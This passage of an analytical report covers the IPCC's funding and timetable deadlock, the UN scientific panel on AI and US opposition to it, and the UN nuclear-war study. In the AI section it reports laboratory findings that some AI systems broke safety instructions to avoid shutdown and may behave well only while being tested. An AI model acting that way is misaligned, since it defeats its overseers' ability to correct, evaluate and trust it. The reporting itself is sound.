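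Sweden promised to raise its contribution by 150%, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an account of the March session in Bangkok. Skea said then that he saw signs of other countries stepping in, as they had in 2017, but by October they had not replaced the lost funding. According to Douglas (2026), in *IPCC*, written for the German climate-sceptic group EIKE, the panel's secretariat said it was receiving 3.5 million Swiss francs a year and needed at least 5.8 million. EIKE is hostile to the IPCC, but these figures fit what the panel's supporters were saying. The head of the UN Environment Programme had warned in Bangkok that spending had exceeded contributions for several years and would empty the trust fund before the end of the assessment.

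The American exit doesn't account for the whole gap, since spending already exceeded income in 2024, when the United States was still paying.

### Nearly three years without a timetable

The quarrel over the seventh assessment began in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. The assessment's three main volumes cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Robert Vautard, the French co-chair of the physical science group, says that agreeing when to finish them normally takes "a matter of minutes", according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report. Governments have now failed to agree on a date at six sessions in a row.

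*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that were still under consideration after the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. The choice among them matters because the Paris Agreement's next stocktake of progress will conclude at a climate summit in late 2028.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
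| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The scientists who lead the working groups proposed option 1. European governments, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American states want all three volumes finished in 2028. Option 3 comes from proposals by Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it ideal. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* also lists Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus among the states that want the last two volumes in 2029. China and Kenya have also asked for more time.

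The states that want to wait say a rushed schedule would shut out poorer countries. Those countries' scientists do IPCC work unpaid on top of other jobs, and their ministries have few people to review thousands of pages. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, has made this argument since 2024, and Kenya is not a big oil exporter with an obvious reason to stall. India adds that the models the IPCC relies on neglect rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. Russia's economy ministry says tying the reports to UN negotiations would threaten the panel's independence.

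Supporters of the 2028 date suspect that some countries simply want delay. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some are using the debate as a "stalling tactic". The first stocktake, in 2023, drew heavily on the IPCC's sixth assessment and led governments to call for a transition away from fossil fuels, which oil exporters do not want repeated. There is also evidence of resistance to the content. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained after the Hangzhou session that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents.

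The least developed countries have the fewest scientists and the smallest ministries, yet as a group they want the reports in 2028, which seriously weakens the argument that this date would disadvantage poorer countries. In Addis Ababa, Zambia suggested that the panel could meet the date and still protect developing countries by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving them more support. Delegates also discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which could have raised the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. The proposal failed because governments couldn't agree on the budget or the timetable.

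The case for 2028 also has a weakness. The technical phase of the stocktake, when experts review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even under option 1, only the physical science volume would be ready by then. The other two would reach ministers before the final summit but too late for the experts' discussions, so the early timetable is now less useful than when the dispute began. The mismatch between the two cycles also predates it. Bomzan notes that during the previous assessment, an IPCC task group considered how to fit a cycle of about seven years to a five-yearly stocktake, and ended in deadlock.

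Kenya's stated reasons are probably sincere, and Saudi Arabia probably has reasons beyond those it has stated. Nobody outside their delegations can confirm this.

### The budget as leverage

In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the timetable until October risked leaving the budget unapproved, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The Addis Ababa session did end without an approved budget or a timetable, and Germany, France, Panama, Belize and the Netherlands complained that other delegations had taken even agreed budget items hostage.

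Governments met again online in early December. States opposed to the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, a French diplomatic source said in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. They gave way when China joined the majority. The panel got a budget of about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027, and governments put off the decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027.

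The IPCC announced that it could continue all its planned work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* reports that governments held back money for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports. A budget also only permits spending, so the reserves will keep shrinking unless contributions rise.

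### Leaving and blocking

The American exit comes closer to backlash than anything else in the panel's history. The United States, a founding member, has rejected the panel's purpose, used a tactic no large donor had used before, and presented it as part of a campaign against a "globalist project". Saudi Arabia, India and Russia have kept to contesting the panel's work within its rules, and say they want a better assessment.

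Opposition from member governments has probably done more damage to the timetable than US withdrawal. Civillini (2024), in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*, reported that China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, South Africa and Kenya were already opposing the faster schedule in August 2024, when the United States still took part under Joe Biden. A government that leaves can withdraw its money and officials, but it can no longer block decisions. Because the panel works by consensus, a single determined member can delay it for years.

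The two pressures also reinforce each other. The panel has lost its largest donor, so each delay costs money it doesn't have, whereas with full reserves it could easily withstand a budget dispute. This gives more leverage to any member willing to withhold consent.

It is hard to say whether the panel would be better off with a hostile American delegation than with none. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that Trump's team "would have only messed things up" in the related treaty negotiations. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, says that the United States often brokered compromises there and that its absence may make agreement harder. Schmidt is probably right about this administration, which sided with Saudi Arabia and Russia in its first term. Biniaz's point applies more to delegations from previous administrations.

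### What survived and what was lost

The IPCC still has 195 member countries, and 115 of them sent delegates to its session in Addis Ababa. Drafting has continued through the dispute. After the session, nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors signed an open letter promising to carry on. Just over half of the lead authors and editors now come from developing countries or economies in transition, compared with 44% of the authors chosen for the previous assessment. The first report of the new cycle, on cities, is due for approval in Singapore.

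The panel's standing outside its own meetings has held up better than its finances. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice treated IPCC reports as the best available science. Ministers from 35 countries wrote before the Addis Ababa session to defend the link between the reports and the negotiations, according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Even the states that want to wait until 2029 say waiting would produce better science, and they have not asked to close the panel.

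The panel has lost American funding, many US federal scientists, and much of the trust between delegations that let it settle routine business quickly. In Bangkok, governments couldn't agree on the minutes of their previous three sessions, because European states wanted the record to show which country had said what and Saudi Arabia objected. They also disagreed about whether a review of the panel's procedures had finished or only just begun. If governments choose the later timetable in Singapore, negotiators at the 2028 summit will have to judge global progress on adaptation and emissions from reports published in 2022.

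## What happened when the UN set up a scientific panel on AI?

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2. The panel, whose 40 members included two American scientists, published its first report that July.

### Consensus in August 2025

In September 2024, a UN advisory body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments committed to both that month. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiation over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, as reported in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific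 Panel* (2025).

At the UN, a text is adopted by consensus when no country asks for a vote, even if some countries disagree with it. The United States could easily have asked for a vote on the AI panel. At the same meeting, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The UN's summary of the meeting, which isn't a verbatim record, contains no American comment on the panel.

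The administration probably stayed silent because it thought the panel too minor to oppose, or hadn't yet decided how to oppose it. It is unlikely to have approved, since a month earlier the White House had complained in its AI Action Plan that international bodies favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence.

### Washington's objection

When the Security Council debated AI on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He argued that heavy regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the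 "ideological fixations" that hold the technology back.

Kratsios was therefore rejecting the authority of international bodies and doubting the danger itself, before the panel had any members or findings. His main charge doesn't fit the panel well, since experts who write reports can't control anything. But he had some reason to suspect that the panel's advice would lead to regulation. At the same meeting, Guterres praised the panel and called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding ban on some autonomous weapons.

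Other speakers also appealed to sovereignty, but for different purposes. Bengio, who later became a co-chair of the panel, warned governments not to cede national sovereignty to AI companies. Algeria's foreign minister wanted states to have sovereignty over their own data. Kratsios himself offered to help allies build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology, though a country that buys its whole AI system from abroad is sovereign only in a limited sense.

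Nationalism didn't make the American position inevitable. CSIS notes that Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI a year later. Under Joe Biden, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. That changed in 2025, when the second Trump administration refused to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit in Paris and then rejected global governance outright in the Security Council.

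The day after Kratsios spoke, the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The American government stayed away. Microsoft and Meta took part, although Meta urged other countries to follow the American plan.

### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended for the panel, and the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote. At the same meeting it appointed two members of a UN inspection unit that way, one of them American.

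She objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

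The complaint about competence is hard to reconcile with the record. The Assembly has had a scientific committee on atomic radiation, with American members, since 1955, and the United States had brought AI to the Assembly two years earlier. The argument about competition is stronger. The panel later reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15%. Any restraint on the most advanced AI, whoever proposed it and however good the reasons, would therefore fall mainly on American companies.

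Paraguay was the only country to vote with the United States. The UN's account of the meeting records no statement from Paraguay's delegate. The country's president has sought close relations with Trump, which may explain the vote, but that is a guess. Tunisia abstained, also without a recorded explanation.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, not to the UN's authority. Its delegate had "serious reservations" about the expert, who he said had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. He supported the panel itself, and Ukraine had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. But the vote covered the whole list, so Ukraine couldn't reject one name without withholding its support from the other 39. Ukraine was contesting an appointment within the panel's rules, whereas the United States objected to the panel's existence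 in its current form.

The countries that voted for the panel didn't all want the same thing from it:

- Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, repeated the bloc's call for a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.
- China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue".
- Cyprus, for the European Union, called the members' independence essential to the panel's legitimacy.
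- Britain said much the same, and urged the members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

CSIS had noticed this division the previous autumn. Many Western states wanted a panel of independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape it. So the 117 votes show wide support for a panel, but some of those governments may not be worried about an AI catastrophe.

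### What the members agreed on

Guterres released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, children, security and human rights.

The members define AI systems as machines that "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The second part closely follows a definition that the OECD's members, including the United States, agreed on in 2023. The definition covers both spam filters and the most advanced chatbots, but the warnings about catastrophe concern only a few very capable models. A government basing a law on the report would have to decide for itself which systems the warnings cover.

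People who have no objection to the UN could also criticize the wording. "Perceive" describes what minds do, and the members also write that models "may understand when they are being tested". Elsewhere they explain that language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Someone who thinks these models only predict text will suspect that the vocabulary makes the models sound more dangerous than they are. The experiments can provide a partial answer to this objection, because a model that behaves differently during a test is a problem for the tester whether or not it understands anything.

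The members' main claim about catastrophic risk is that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They describe two ways this could happen. One is misuse, in which AI lets a person with little training carry out attacks that used to require experts in fields such as computer security or biotechnology. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its instructions and people can't reliably stop it.

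The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. The United Nations report says that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models found large numbers of unknown software flaws within a few weeks in spring 2026. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Firefox's developers used to fix between 20 and 30 security bugs a month, but in April 2026, with AI's help, they fixed 423. This ability helps defenders who get the model first, but attackers could use it to break in, so the models' developers restricted access.

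On loss of control, the members argue that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which would make a good result weak evidence that the model is safe. Finally, AI companies reportedly use AI to write about 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and leave less time to solve these problems.

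Most of this evidence comes from experiments, and the panel's summary gives no probability or date for a catastrophe. The members call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. This is a fair description of the problem with a rapidly changing technology, but a sceptic can't easily test the argument, since a lack of evidence becomes a further reason to hurry.

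### The need for agreement

Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, she calls the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The panel's members, who come from 37 countries, had never worked together before February and wrote the text in about a month and a half. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which she says pulled the text towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims.

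This is plausible, though it depends on who was negotiating. If the members were already more worried about AI than most experts, a compromise among them would still reflect that worry. Bengio had been warning about AI publicly for years. The membership does ease the nationalist fear that a rival government will write the text. The panel has two Chinese members, one Russian and two Americans, so a Chinese member who wanted to slant a finding would have had to persuade American colleagues to accept it. But the members agreed only broadly, so a persistent member might still have got a sentence past doubtful colleagues.

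The haste also led to some careless editing. In the summary, the members write that automated laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, but in the main text the tenfold gain is in the amount of data those laboratories handle, which is a much smaller achievement. The members also write in the summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, the earlier date is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. Neither mistake concerns catastrophic risk, but small errors can damage a scientific body's credibility, as the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers did.

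### Why the panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked why the panel wouldn't say what governments should do. One asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. This was a practical question because the American government had just lifted restrictions on two of Anthropic's models. A reporter from Agence France-Presse said that the IPCC had spent years describing climate science without making recommendations, and that "it didn't work".

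Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. He mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries and said people who had seen it had advised the panel to separate science from policy. Governments could discuss policy at the Global Dialogue, and scientists could campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa do. Ressa thought the lack of prescriptions made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

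The co-chairs' reasoning is good and partly answers the sovereignty objection, because a government that dislikes the panel's findings can't complain that the panel has told it which laws to pass.

But the members didn't keep science and policy entirely apart. They write that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems, and suggest that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. Most awkwardly, they state as a premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". No experiment could establish this, and it is exactly what the American government disputes. The panel could have left it out without weakening the science.

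Guterres also drew a political conclusion at the launch. After warning that without shared rules governments would have less say in how AI develops, he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Both remarks would have reinforced any existing suspicion that the science was there to prepare the ground for rules. That suspicion is less fair because the Geneva meeting produced no rules.

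### The dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 UN member states invited. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. She was a working-level representative, well below a minister. The US government had boycotted the launch in September and called the dialogue an overreach in February, so sending anyone was a small change. The same administration sent no delegation to the IPCC.

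Speaking for the EU, the European Commission's Roberto Viola stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, in which governments compete by weakening their safeguards. This account comes from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

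More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This supports the more cautious reading of the vote in February. Many governments want the UN to work on AI because they fear being left out of it, and they would probably lose some interest in a panel that wrote only about catastrophe.

Two weeks later, Brookings gathered policy specialists who spoke on condition of anonymity. Several thought the dialogue had gone fairly well. They credited the panel's report with moving the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and some saw the Geneva dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI policy. Others found the discussion abstract and saw no clear next step, partly because the UN was about to change leadership. The group agreed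 that American involvement would make any such forum more likely to succeed.

The day after the dialogue ended, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues published a complaint that the panel disclosed too little about its funding and its members' interests. The complaint may threaten the panel more than the American objection does. Better disclosure wouldn't satisfy the United States, but the EU and Britain had both said that their trust depended on the panel's independence, and they might withdraw it if the panel ignored the complaint. Members could easily publish declarations of interest, and the UN could easily publish the terms of each donation.

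### A similar report from outside the UN

The UN panel followed an earlier international attempt to assess the dangers of AI, the British-commissioned report that Bengio leads. Now called the International AI Safety Report, it grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. An interim version came out in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide its secretariat until countries settle on a long-term international home.

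| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Commissioned by Britain | Created by the UN General Assembly |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Experts | More than 100 | 40 |
| Role of governments | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Assembly appoints the members |
| Subject | Safety of the most advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
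| American position | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 edition | Voted against appointing the members |

Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had refused to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, told the magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It wasn't clear whether they disliked the content or were withdrawing from international commitments.

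Either way, the refusal casts doubt on the reasons the American delegate gave the General Assembly that same month. Britain is a close ally, and its report has nothing to do with the UN's mandate. If the administration had mainly been worried about the UN overstepping its role, it would have had good reason to support this arrangement. It seems more likely that the administration was reluctant to endorse any international warning about AI.

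Specialists at Brookings noted that the two reports identify many of the same dangers, including threats to jobs and AI help with biological weapons, and the same weakness in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Bengio leads one report and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much the same published research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

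The overlap also raises the question of whether the world needs both. The British project can concentrate on safety and go into more technical detail. The UN panel has to cover farming, schools and much else, but it reports to every government, including many that had no part in the British project. A government that only wanted the best available account of catastrophic risk could rely on the British project, but one that wants some say over who writes the account would find the UN panel more attractive.

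### Effects on the United States and on the panel

The American objection to the panel attracted almost no support. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all close American allies, joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel, and Japan helped to pay for it. The vote of 117 to 2 slightly exaggerates American isolation, because 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded neither a vote nor an abstention, and some may have wanted to avoid offending Washington. Many governments evidently saw no need to choose between American technology and a UN panel. In June 2026, 34 other governments still signed an American statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

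The panel's scientific work seems to have suffered little. The members started on time, American scientists took part and governments had no power to change the text. The panel's biggest handicap is still that it depends on what developers choose to share, and many of the leading developers are American. A supportive American government might have encouraged those companies to share more. But this administration hadn't forced them to share test results with anyone, so the loss may be small.

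The American rejection damaged the dialogue more than the panel. CSIS judged in 2025 that it substantially reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance, because governments can't do much about advanced AI without the country that leads the field. Sending an adviser to Geneva doesn't change that. The opposition isolated the United States on this issue and weakened the prospects for joint action on the panel's findings.

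The General Assembly can decide by vote, which gives the panel a protection that the IPCC, with its consensus rule, lacks. The American challenge to the panel was over in an afternoon. The panel's members will serve until February 2029, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Governments that want the dialogue to continue can extend its mandate even if the United States votes against them.

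## Why did nuclear-armed states oppose a study of nuclear war?

Britain, France and Russia voted against a UN study of nuclear war in 2024, probably because its findings could weaken the case for weapons they rely on. Of the three, only Russia had a government that most people would call nationalist.

### The votes

Ireland and New Zealand proposed the study in October 2024 in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The committee approved it on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, and the full General Assembly approved it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions.

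| Nuclear-armed state | Committee, 1 November | General Assembly, 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Russia | Against | Against |
| United States | Abstained | No vote recorded |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| China | In favour | In favour |

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign, published the committee votes in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). The Assembly votes are in the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

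Nationalism explains little of the opposition. Britain opposed the panel under Keir Starmer's Labour government and France did so under Emmanuel Macron, while the United States abstained under Joe Biden. Italy voted for the panel under Giorgia Meloni, who leads a nationalist party. So did Argentina under Javier Milei, who had denounced the UN in a speech there that September. Paraguay also voted in favour, though it was later the only country to join the United States in voting against the AI panel's members. Hungary abstained under Viktor Orbán, but so did Spain under a Socialist-led government.

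Membership of NATO, the American-led alliance, predicts the votes better, though not perfectly. In December, 20 of its 32 members abstained and nine voted in favour. Those nine included Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, where outside experts think the United States stores nuclear bombs, so a government can apparently rely on nuclear weapons and still support a study of their effects.

### Britain's explanation

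Britain's disarmament ambassador, David Riley, accepted that a nuclear war could be devastating, but argued in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that governments had recognised this in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and many times since. Research was abundant, he said, so a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence" or bring disarmament closer. He also called its aims ill-defined and hoped voluntary contributions would cover its cost, but did not mention sovereignty. *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024) quotes a blunter remark from a Foreign Office spokesperson, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that," and reports that France and Russia gave no official explanation.

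Governments already know that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they don't know how terrible it would be for countries that took no part in it. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in Nature Food that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. But in 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had modelled an Indian-Pakistani war and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet much. A government deciding how much grain to store would want to know which study is right.

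The UN last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. It published a general study of nuclear weapons in 1991 (Global Issues, *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out in a 2026 speech that the 1980s work doesn't cover how the effects of even a limited war would spread through today's interconnected economy (Nakamitsu, in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). American military planners may not know how they would spread either, since a 2023 US National Academies study found that their models concentrate on immediate effects.

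Riley's objection about new evidence would also apply to the IPCC, which reviews published research and which Britain supports. The nuclear panel can also commission its own studies. In April 2024, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had joined the other G7 academies in saying that scientists have a duty to keep developing the evidence on nuclear war.

His complaint that the study's aims are ill-defined is stronger. The panel must study "a nuclear war", which could involve a few dozen small weapons or several thousand large ones. The resolution lets the panel choose the scenarios, and that choice will largely determine how many deaths it predicts.

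### Deterrence

In nuclear deterrence, a government tries to prevent an attack by persuading its enemy that it would strike back. But if smoke from the enemy's burning cities would also ruin harvests at home, striking back would starve the government's own people, and the enemy may stop believing the threat.

Christopher Yeaw, of a research centre sponsored by the American military's Strategic Command, spoke to a National Academies committee in May 2023. Diaz-Maurin reports that he warned against giving Russia and China the impression that environmental concern had left the United States "self-deterred". Robock, a climatologist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, took this to mean that officials have an interest in denying how bad a war would be. But Yeaw was talking about the signal sent to an enemy, and he didn't say the science was wrong.

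A supporter of deterrence could also welcome an alarming finding, because it would make the enemy more afraid of starting a war. Such a finding would most weaken threats to use nuclear weapons first, which are harder to believe if the attacker would starve too. NATO and Russia both keep the option of first use open, while China has promised since 1964 not to use it. This fits China's vote, although India has made a similar promise and abstained.

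China may have had a simpler motive. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Diaz-Maurin that the vote let China present itself as more responsible than the other nuclear powers. That might ease the pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal and join arms control talks.

Russia's vote against the study suggests that it expected the study to harm its interests, perhaps because it uses nuclear threats to keep other countries out of its war in Ukraine. If it had agreed with nationalists that alarming reports restrain open societies while dictatorships ignore them, it should have voted for the study and let Western voters read it.

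### The ban treaty

The idea for the panel came from the scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. They recommended a UN study in December 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will. Their co-chair, the Princeton physicist Zia Mian, campaigned for it, arguing in part that people in countries not involved in a war deserve to know what it would do to them. Robock said the report would "speed up the adoption" of the ban, and New Zealand said the panel would help build momentum towards disarmament.

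Britain and France had good reason to see the study as a step towards a ban they reject, because its supporters described it that way themselves. Those statements are unusually direct evidence for Bolton's argument about advice leading to treaties. The report would not oblige any government to join the ban, but it might make staying out harder to defend to voters.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban's first review conference in late 2026, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI. Riley didn't mention deterrence or the ban when he explained the British vote, so their influence on it is an inference from Britain's policies.

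### The claims of lobbying

Three days before the committee vote, the British campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility accused British officials of urging other NATO members to vote no. The group's *Stop hobbling UN research on nuclear war impacts, scientists tell UK government* (2024) attributes the claim to unnamed sources within the UN system. Reaching Critical Will writes that Britain and France "reportedly" lobbied NATO members without success.

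Both groups were campaigning for the resolution, and neither names a source or produces a document to support the claim. The claim is plausible because governments lobby their allies before most contested votes. No ally joined Britain and France in voting no, but the many abstentions could reflect pressure, loyalty or similar doubts about the panel.

In May 2025, the World Health Organization's members voted 86 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to update its own studies of nuclear war and health. No NATO country voted yes, according to a doctors' campaigner quoted in Health Policy Watch's *WHO gets mandate to update its work on health impacts*. If he is right, allies that had supported the UN panel five months earlier withheld support from a similar study, which makes their behaviour more puzzling. They may have thought one study was enough.

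### Fallout and the committee of 1955

The nuclear powers once found a scientific committee useful. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the boat's crew died that September. Protests spread across Japan, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. *The Security of All Peoples* (Betre, Mian and Patton, 2026) reports that Asian and African delegates at the 1955 Bandung Conference called for a ban on nuclear weapons and proposed joint research on the effects of tests.

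The United States and Britain wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, so they backed a UN committee to collect and evaluate radiation measurements. This would respond to protests against the tests without limiting them. The General Assembly created the committee, UNSCEAR, in December 1955 without opposition, and gave it no mandate to recommend a ban. The United States supported the creation of the IPCC for similar reasons three decades later.

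UNSCEAR's findings were less reassuring than its sponsors might have hoped. In its first report, in 1958, the committee warned that even small doses of radiation might cause genetic harm, and said that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health. Most members rejected a Soviet proposal that the committee call for an immediate end to tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. The committee's figures gave them a common account of the danger, but public protest and the Cuban missile crisis probably mattered more. France, a founding member of UNSCEAR, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

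The three powers could accept the findings on fallout with little difficulty, by moving their tests underground and continuing to build weapons. A finding that smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine would be harder to accept, because a state would have to own fewer weapons or aim fewer at cities, and either would change its strategy. This may be why a study looks more threatening to nuclear-armed states now than it did in 1955.

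### Nuclear winter and the study of 1988

The next dispute began in 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that a nuclear war could burn about a million square kilometres of forest and release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. According to *O que é inverno nuclear?*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, this would have blocked at least half of the midday sunlight across the northern hemisphere. A year later, a group including Brian Toon and the astronomer Carl Sagan named the resulting cold and darkness "nuclear winter".

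Sagan used the result to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and critics accused him of overselling a crude model. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found a milder cooling that could still ruin harvests. Ronald Reagan's Defense Department had accepted in 1985 that such effects were possible, but concluded that they strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence, rather than for the cuts Sagan wanted.

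The General Assembly addressed the subject in resolutions in 1985 and 1986. The resulting study, published in 1988, confirmed that the climatic effects of nuclear war would be an extreme danger to all countries, including those far from the explosions.

The 1988 UN study is hard to link to any government's decision. Superinteressante says that research on nuclear winter contributed to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him. But he signed the treaty before the UN study came out, so the credit belongs to the scientists who did the original work. The study's weak record is the best evidence for Britain's claim that another one wouldn't bring disarmament closer, but it doesn't show that governments already have the answers.

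### The new panel

Guterres named the panel's 21 members in July 2025, and they first met that September in New York. They chose Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as chair. The vice-chair, Andrew Haines, is British, although Britain voted against the study.

The members work in three groups. The first studies blast, fire, radiation and climate; the second studies direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems; and the third studies how the damage spreads through economies and governments. The members must also say where scientists agree and where more research is needed. In October 2025 Cetto told the First Committee that the groups were meeting every two or three weeks and discussing scenarios, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 11th plenary meeting* (2025). The panel consulted governments and campaigners in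 April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for that September. Its report is due before the General Assembly in 2027. Ireland and New Zealand have helped pay for the work, but neither Nakamitsu's speech nor UNODA's page on the panel gives a budget.

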